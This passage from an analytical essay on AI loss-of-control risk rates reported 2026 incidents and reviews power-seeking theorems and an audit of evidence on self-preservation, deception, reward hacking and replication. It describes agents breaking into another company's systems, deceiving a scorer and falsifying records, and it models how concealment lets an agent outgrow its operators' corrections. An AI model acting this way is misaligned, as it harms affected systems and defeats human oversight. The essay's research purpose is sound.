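| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or AI that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
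| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrective measures don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the OpenAI incident at Level 2, together with incidents involving Anthropic's models and agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute. It reasoned that the agents had affected real systems and that all the cases involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

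Level 3 seems a better fit. The institute itself identified two of the behaviours in the OpenAI incident, one of them goal misgeneralisation. It also noted that earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle, which suggests growing capability. The reports published on 26 August strengthen the case for a higher level, because they describe falsified records and far more coordination.

One could even argue for Level 4, since the agents broke into another company's systems and tried to conceal how they had reached their answers. But they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, and such incidents weren't widespread. The scale joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case must meet. Someone who considered only where the agents were running could argue for Level 1. If careful readers can defend any level from 1 to 4, officials can't safely tie an automatic response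 to a level.

### Drift below the warning threshold

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but their warning levels rise mainly when someone documents incidents, and weaker oversight finds fewer of them. For example, a company might have 20 serious incidents a month and detect 10. If incidents increase by 5% a month while the detection rate falls by 5% of its value each month, then after two years the company has about 64 incidents a month and detects about 9. The number of detected incidents has fallen slightly, so it gives no grounds for raising the warning level.

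The seven behaviours also describe only AI systems, not the people who oversee them. For example, "Model and behaviour drift" covers changes in a model but not a growing backlog of code reviews. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. These measures could worsen before an incident occurs. Companies could publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because the full figures might help an attacker.

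Companies would also need to estimate how many faults they miss. They could regularly plant known faults in a safe test system and record how many the reviewers and monitors catch. A falling catch rate would reveal the drift in the example above, even if the number of detected incidents barely changed.

### Why hazard analysis gives no probability

None of these methods can estimate how likely a catastrophe is. To do that, analysts usually divide the path to disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. For cyberattacks by people, they have decades of records and an agreed way to describe the steps. Carlucci and colleagues point out that catastrophic loss of control has no past cases and no agreed steps, and that tests of how often models misbehave are still immature. They therefore decline even to rank the hazards they found.

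A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual chance is constant and the years are independent, five years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 45%. The number of hazards is also a poor measure of risk, since Carlucci and colleagues' analysis gave either 250 causes or 30, depending on how finely they divided the causes.

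Warning levels don't fill this gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that loss of control should be a security priority even if the worst outcome has only a 5% chance of happening. This is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and they don't estimate the actual chance.

A company could use its own records to estimate narrower quantities, such as how often a stop command arrives too late. OpenAI has reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months of monitoring. To calculate a rate of misbehaviour from that count, it would also need to know how many alerts were false and how many cases its monitors missed.

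## Power-seeking, and an audit of the evidence for it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently did so to learn how an automatic scorer worked. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals would seek the same few means, some of which would bring them into conflict with people. If so, an AI system could become dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous goal.

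### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the argument. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the means Bostrom identified: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. An AI system that only wanted to calculate digits of pi, for example, could calculate more of them with more computers, and it couldn't calculate any once someone had switched it off. Bostrom also thinks that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. These two claims lead him to suggest that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

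The loop arises because an agent can use resources both to acquire more resources and to make itself harder to correct. Suppose its resources grow by 10% each round and its operators then take back 12% of the total. The net gain per round is 1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97, so the agent's resources shrink. If it spends enough on concealment that the operators recover only 8%, the gain rises to about 1.01 and its resources grow, although it acquires them no faster than before.

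Planning drives this loop, whereas in substrate-needs convergence, selection acts from outside the system. A motive to acquire resources doesn't determine the loop's gain, so someone could accept Bostrom's thesis and still expect operators to take resources back faster than agents acquire them.

### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time.

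They define the power of a state, s, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The discount rate, γ, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the better of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

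The theorems concern "most" reward functions, in a special sense. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of its rewards among the states support the claim as contradict it.

For example, suppose an agent can end up shut down or in any of nine other places, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. If all ten rewards differ, shutdown is the best outcome in only a tenth of the ways to assign them to the ten outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown if enough other lasting outcomes are available. In Pac-Man, for instance, an agent that dies immediately can reach only one final screen, while one that stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes. They also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate, but only in environments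 that meet strict symmetry conditions.

Turner and colleagues state most of the limits clearly. Trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, and designers don't choose rewards at random. In some environments, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

### From useful to worth pursuing

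Gallow argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that having resources might be useful to an agent with the claim that acquiring them is rational. The second doesn't follow from the first. Gallow could do more as a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, a robot that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and hoard computers.

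Gallow then tests the more relevant claim by supposing that a superintelligence's desires are random. He finds that rationality would bias it towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving itself. His results overlap with those of Turner and colleagues where shutdown removes later choices, but having more choices needn't mean having power over anyone. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes part of what Gallow accepts, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

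In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that an agent might seek power without seeking enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every rival.

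Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the shutdown state in the earlier example with "Dreamland", a group of 91 harmless states, such as counting sheep or counting goats, that the agent can move between but never leave. Dreamland now contains the best outcome in 91% of the rearrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to enter it. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then we can't predict what a sensible agent will do about shutdown by counting states either.

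The familiar problem with counting possibilities is serious here because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. To predict what trained systems will do, we need to know which goals training tends to produce.

Turner and Tadepalli reply to part of this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They extend the theorems to any decision-maker, optimal or not, that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its settings, such as its reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power to the extent that they optimise their training reward. Thorstad answers that the link from reward settings to a trained agent's goals is speculation well beyond the proofs.

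He is right that the theorems don't show trained systems will seek power. But his objections don't rule this out, because developers could intend a harmless goal and still train a system that has a different one. The dispute therefore depends on evidence about trained systems.

### Nineteen studies and eight properties

Uuk and colleagues audited that evidence. They chose 19 studies of eight properties that could help a power-seeking AI system escape control. Some studies covered several properties, so they assessed 25 study-property pairs. The audit concentrates on what AI systems can do, because there is less research on what they tend to do.

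For each pair, three of the six authors separately rated three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure. A model that recognises a test might understand its situation, or it might have memorised the questions.
- Content validity is whether the test covers all the important aspects of the property.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, with other models and prompts and in realistic conditions.

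The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. Three ratings then gave each pair a label.

| Ratings for the three kinds of validity | Evidence for the property | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| No "insufficient", at least two "caution" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
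| No "insufficient", at least two "reasonable" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues then combined the labels for each property. A property is highly plausible only if at least one study earned that label and no study gave weak or strong evidence against it. It is weakly plausible if that is the best label any study earned and most of the usable evidence supports the property. The same rules apply to evidence against a property. A property is speculative if every study is speculative or if the evidence for and against it is about equal.

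| Property | Meaning | Studies for and against | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without direction | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 1 and 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
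| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in a reward | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible |

No study had high external validity. The raters chose "caution" for 24 of the 25 pairs and "insufficient" for the other. Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", but that phrase describes the general state of the evidence and doesn't come from a formula.

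Both studies of autonomous replication were good enough to count as evidence, but they disagreed. One found that AI systems could copy themselves, while the other tested many of the necessary skills and found that models fell short. Neither study had an AI system keep itself running while it acquired money and computers and avoided detection.

### How a striking result earns a weak label

In a 2025 study, Lynch and colleagues placed 16 major AI models in crises that threatened them with shutdown, and the models showed self-preserving behaviour. All three raters chose "caution" for all three kinds of validity, even though the result seems to directly confirm Bostrom's prediction.

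Construct validity was weakened because models sometimes reasoned about their value to the organisation, not about their own survival. The scenarios also made a harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the model might have been solving the problem it was given or playing a role. The study covered sudden threats but not quieter forms of self-preservation, such as hiding an ability or gathering resources in advance, which limited its content validity. External validity was limited because the scenarios were artificial and made the threat very obvious.

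Three "caution" ratings and a positive result give "weakly plausible". A result of "highly plausible" would have required two "reasonable" ratings. The study could have improved its ratings by, for example, including harmless ways for a model to preserve its goal and testing whether models prepared for shutdowns that were still far off.

Ratings of the same study for strategic deception show how much can depend on one rater. For construct validity, one rater chose "reasonable", one "caution" and one "insufficient", and they settled on "caution". If they had settled on "insufficient", the label would have fallen to "speculative".

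### A grade for the evidence

"Weakly plausible" means that there is some evidence for a property but the evidence has important flaws. It isn't a probability. Suppose most patients improved in the only trial of a drug, but the trial was small and badly run. The evidence that the drug works would be weak whether or not it actually worked.

A regulator therefore can't calculate an expected loss by multiplying "weakly plausible" by the harm from a catastrophe, or treat it as a reason to relax. Uuk and colleagues recommend collecting better evidence in response.

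### How reliable are the labels?

The three raters agreed completely on 45 of their 75 decisions. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time, but they chose "caution" so often that random ratings in the same proportions would have agreed about 64% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is therefore only 0.24. Another measure that is less affected by lopsided ratings is 0.67. The ratings also weren't fully independent, because the raters could see possible flaws in the studies that language models had suggested.

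Uuk and colleagues tested how much the results might change if raters were stricter or more generous. With stricter ratings, strategic deception would be the only property still weakly plausible. With more generous ratings, agency and strategic deception could become highly plausible, and situational awareness would rise from weakly implausible to weakly plausible.

The audit's result for strategic deception under more generous ratings seems to break the audit's own rules. One study found weak evidence against that property, and the rules don't allow a result of "highly plausible" when any study does so. More generous ratings could strengthen that study's evidence, but it would still count against the property.

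The emphasis on external validity is also slightly misleading, because a study can receive a "highly" label without it. One study did so with tests of situational awareness that were rated "reasonable" for construct and content validity but "caution" for external validity. Five pairs with positive results already had "reasonable" construct validity. Those studies could have received "highly plausible" under equally artificial conditions if they had covered their properties more fully.

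### What the verdict leaves out

The audit covers AI systems released up to mid-2025, and its search for studies ended in August 2025. The cutoff matters most for situational awareness. In 2026, Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model that frequently mentioned it might be in a test. Because of this, Apollo concluded that the results couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment. The audit's rating of "weakly implausible" is therefore a poor guide to current models.

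Uuk and colleagues also favoured influential studies, so they may have included too many striking positive results. They reply that this makes their cautious verdict more convincing, since even a favourable selection produced only weak labels. This is a good argument for rating the evidence as weak, but not for concluding that it is positive overall. The label for goal misgeneralisation rests on one study, so a single negative study of similar quality would change it to speculative. For agency, persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation, two negative studies would be enough.

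Rating each property separately leaves out how they work together. An AI system that deceives people but can't recognise a test may reveal itself during one, while a system that can do both might pass. Even with all eight properties, a system might not be able to escape control, and nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine.

Resource acquisition, which would drive the loop, isn't one of the eight properties, and the self-preservation studies didn't test it either. The audit therefore provides some evidence about abilities a power-seeking system would use, but almost none about whether gaining resources leads such a system to seek more.

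Uuk and colleagues deliberately leave out passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. Their conclusion therefore doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, which could happen with AI systems that never deceive anyone or resist shutdown. It also doesn't apply to substrate-needs convergence or to loops through training data. Even if all eight properties were highly implausible, that wouldn't weaken any of these threat models.

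### Evidence that researchers can safely collect

Uuk and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous properties both responsibly and with high external validity. They don't argue for this in detail, but the most realistic test of whether an AI system could spread across the internet would be to let it try, which would be dangerous.

The limit is probably less severe than this suggests. To be rated "reasonable" for external validity, a study needs a good range of models, fairly realistic conditions, several kinds of prompt, and some check on whether models recognise the test. Researchers can do all of this with harmless tasks or in isolated networks, though they can't responsibly observe the whole path to a catastrophe. Models that recognise tests are a separate problem, because even a realistic test might not show how they behave elsewhere.

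Incidents in real use can supply some of the missing evidence. In the July 2026 incident, agents attacked another company's servers, which no responsible researcher would have arranged as a test. But incidents have no control group, and a system that concealed its behaviour well might never appear in the records. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring and incident reports alongside more realistic tests and independent evaluators.

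Experiments that test individual steps toward a loss of control are also useful, but demonstrating one step doesn't show that the whole sequence would occur. For example, an AI system that copies itself in a laboratory has shown one of the abilities it would need to escape control. The *International AI Safety Report* finds growing evidence of such abilities but concludes that they aren't yet sufficient for a loss of control.

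Researchers could also test the resource loop at low stakes. They could give agents ordinary tasks with unrelated goals and randomly assign each agent a small or large budget of money, computing power and permissions. They would record how much each agent acquired beyond what its task required, and how often it got around attempts to take the surplus back. If 10 extra units at the start led to 8 extra surplus units in the next round, after those attempts, the gain would be about 0.8. Some tasks should make extra resources useless, to check whether agents seek them anyway.

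If agents with many different goals acquired more resources and resisted correction more when given larger budgets, that would support both instrumental convergence and the loop. If agents took only what their tasks required, even when more was easy to get and would have helped, that would be evidence against instrumental convergence in those systems. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models and disguise it as ordinary work.
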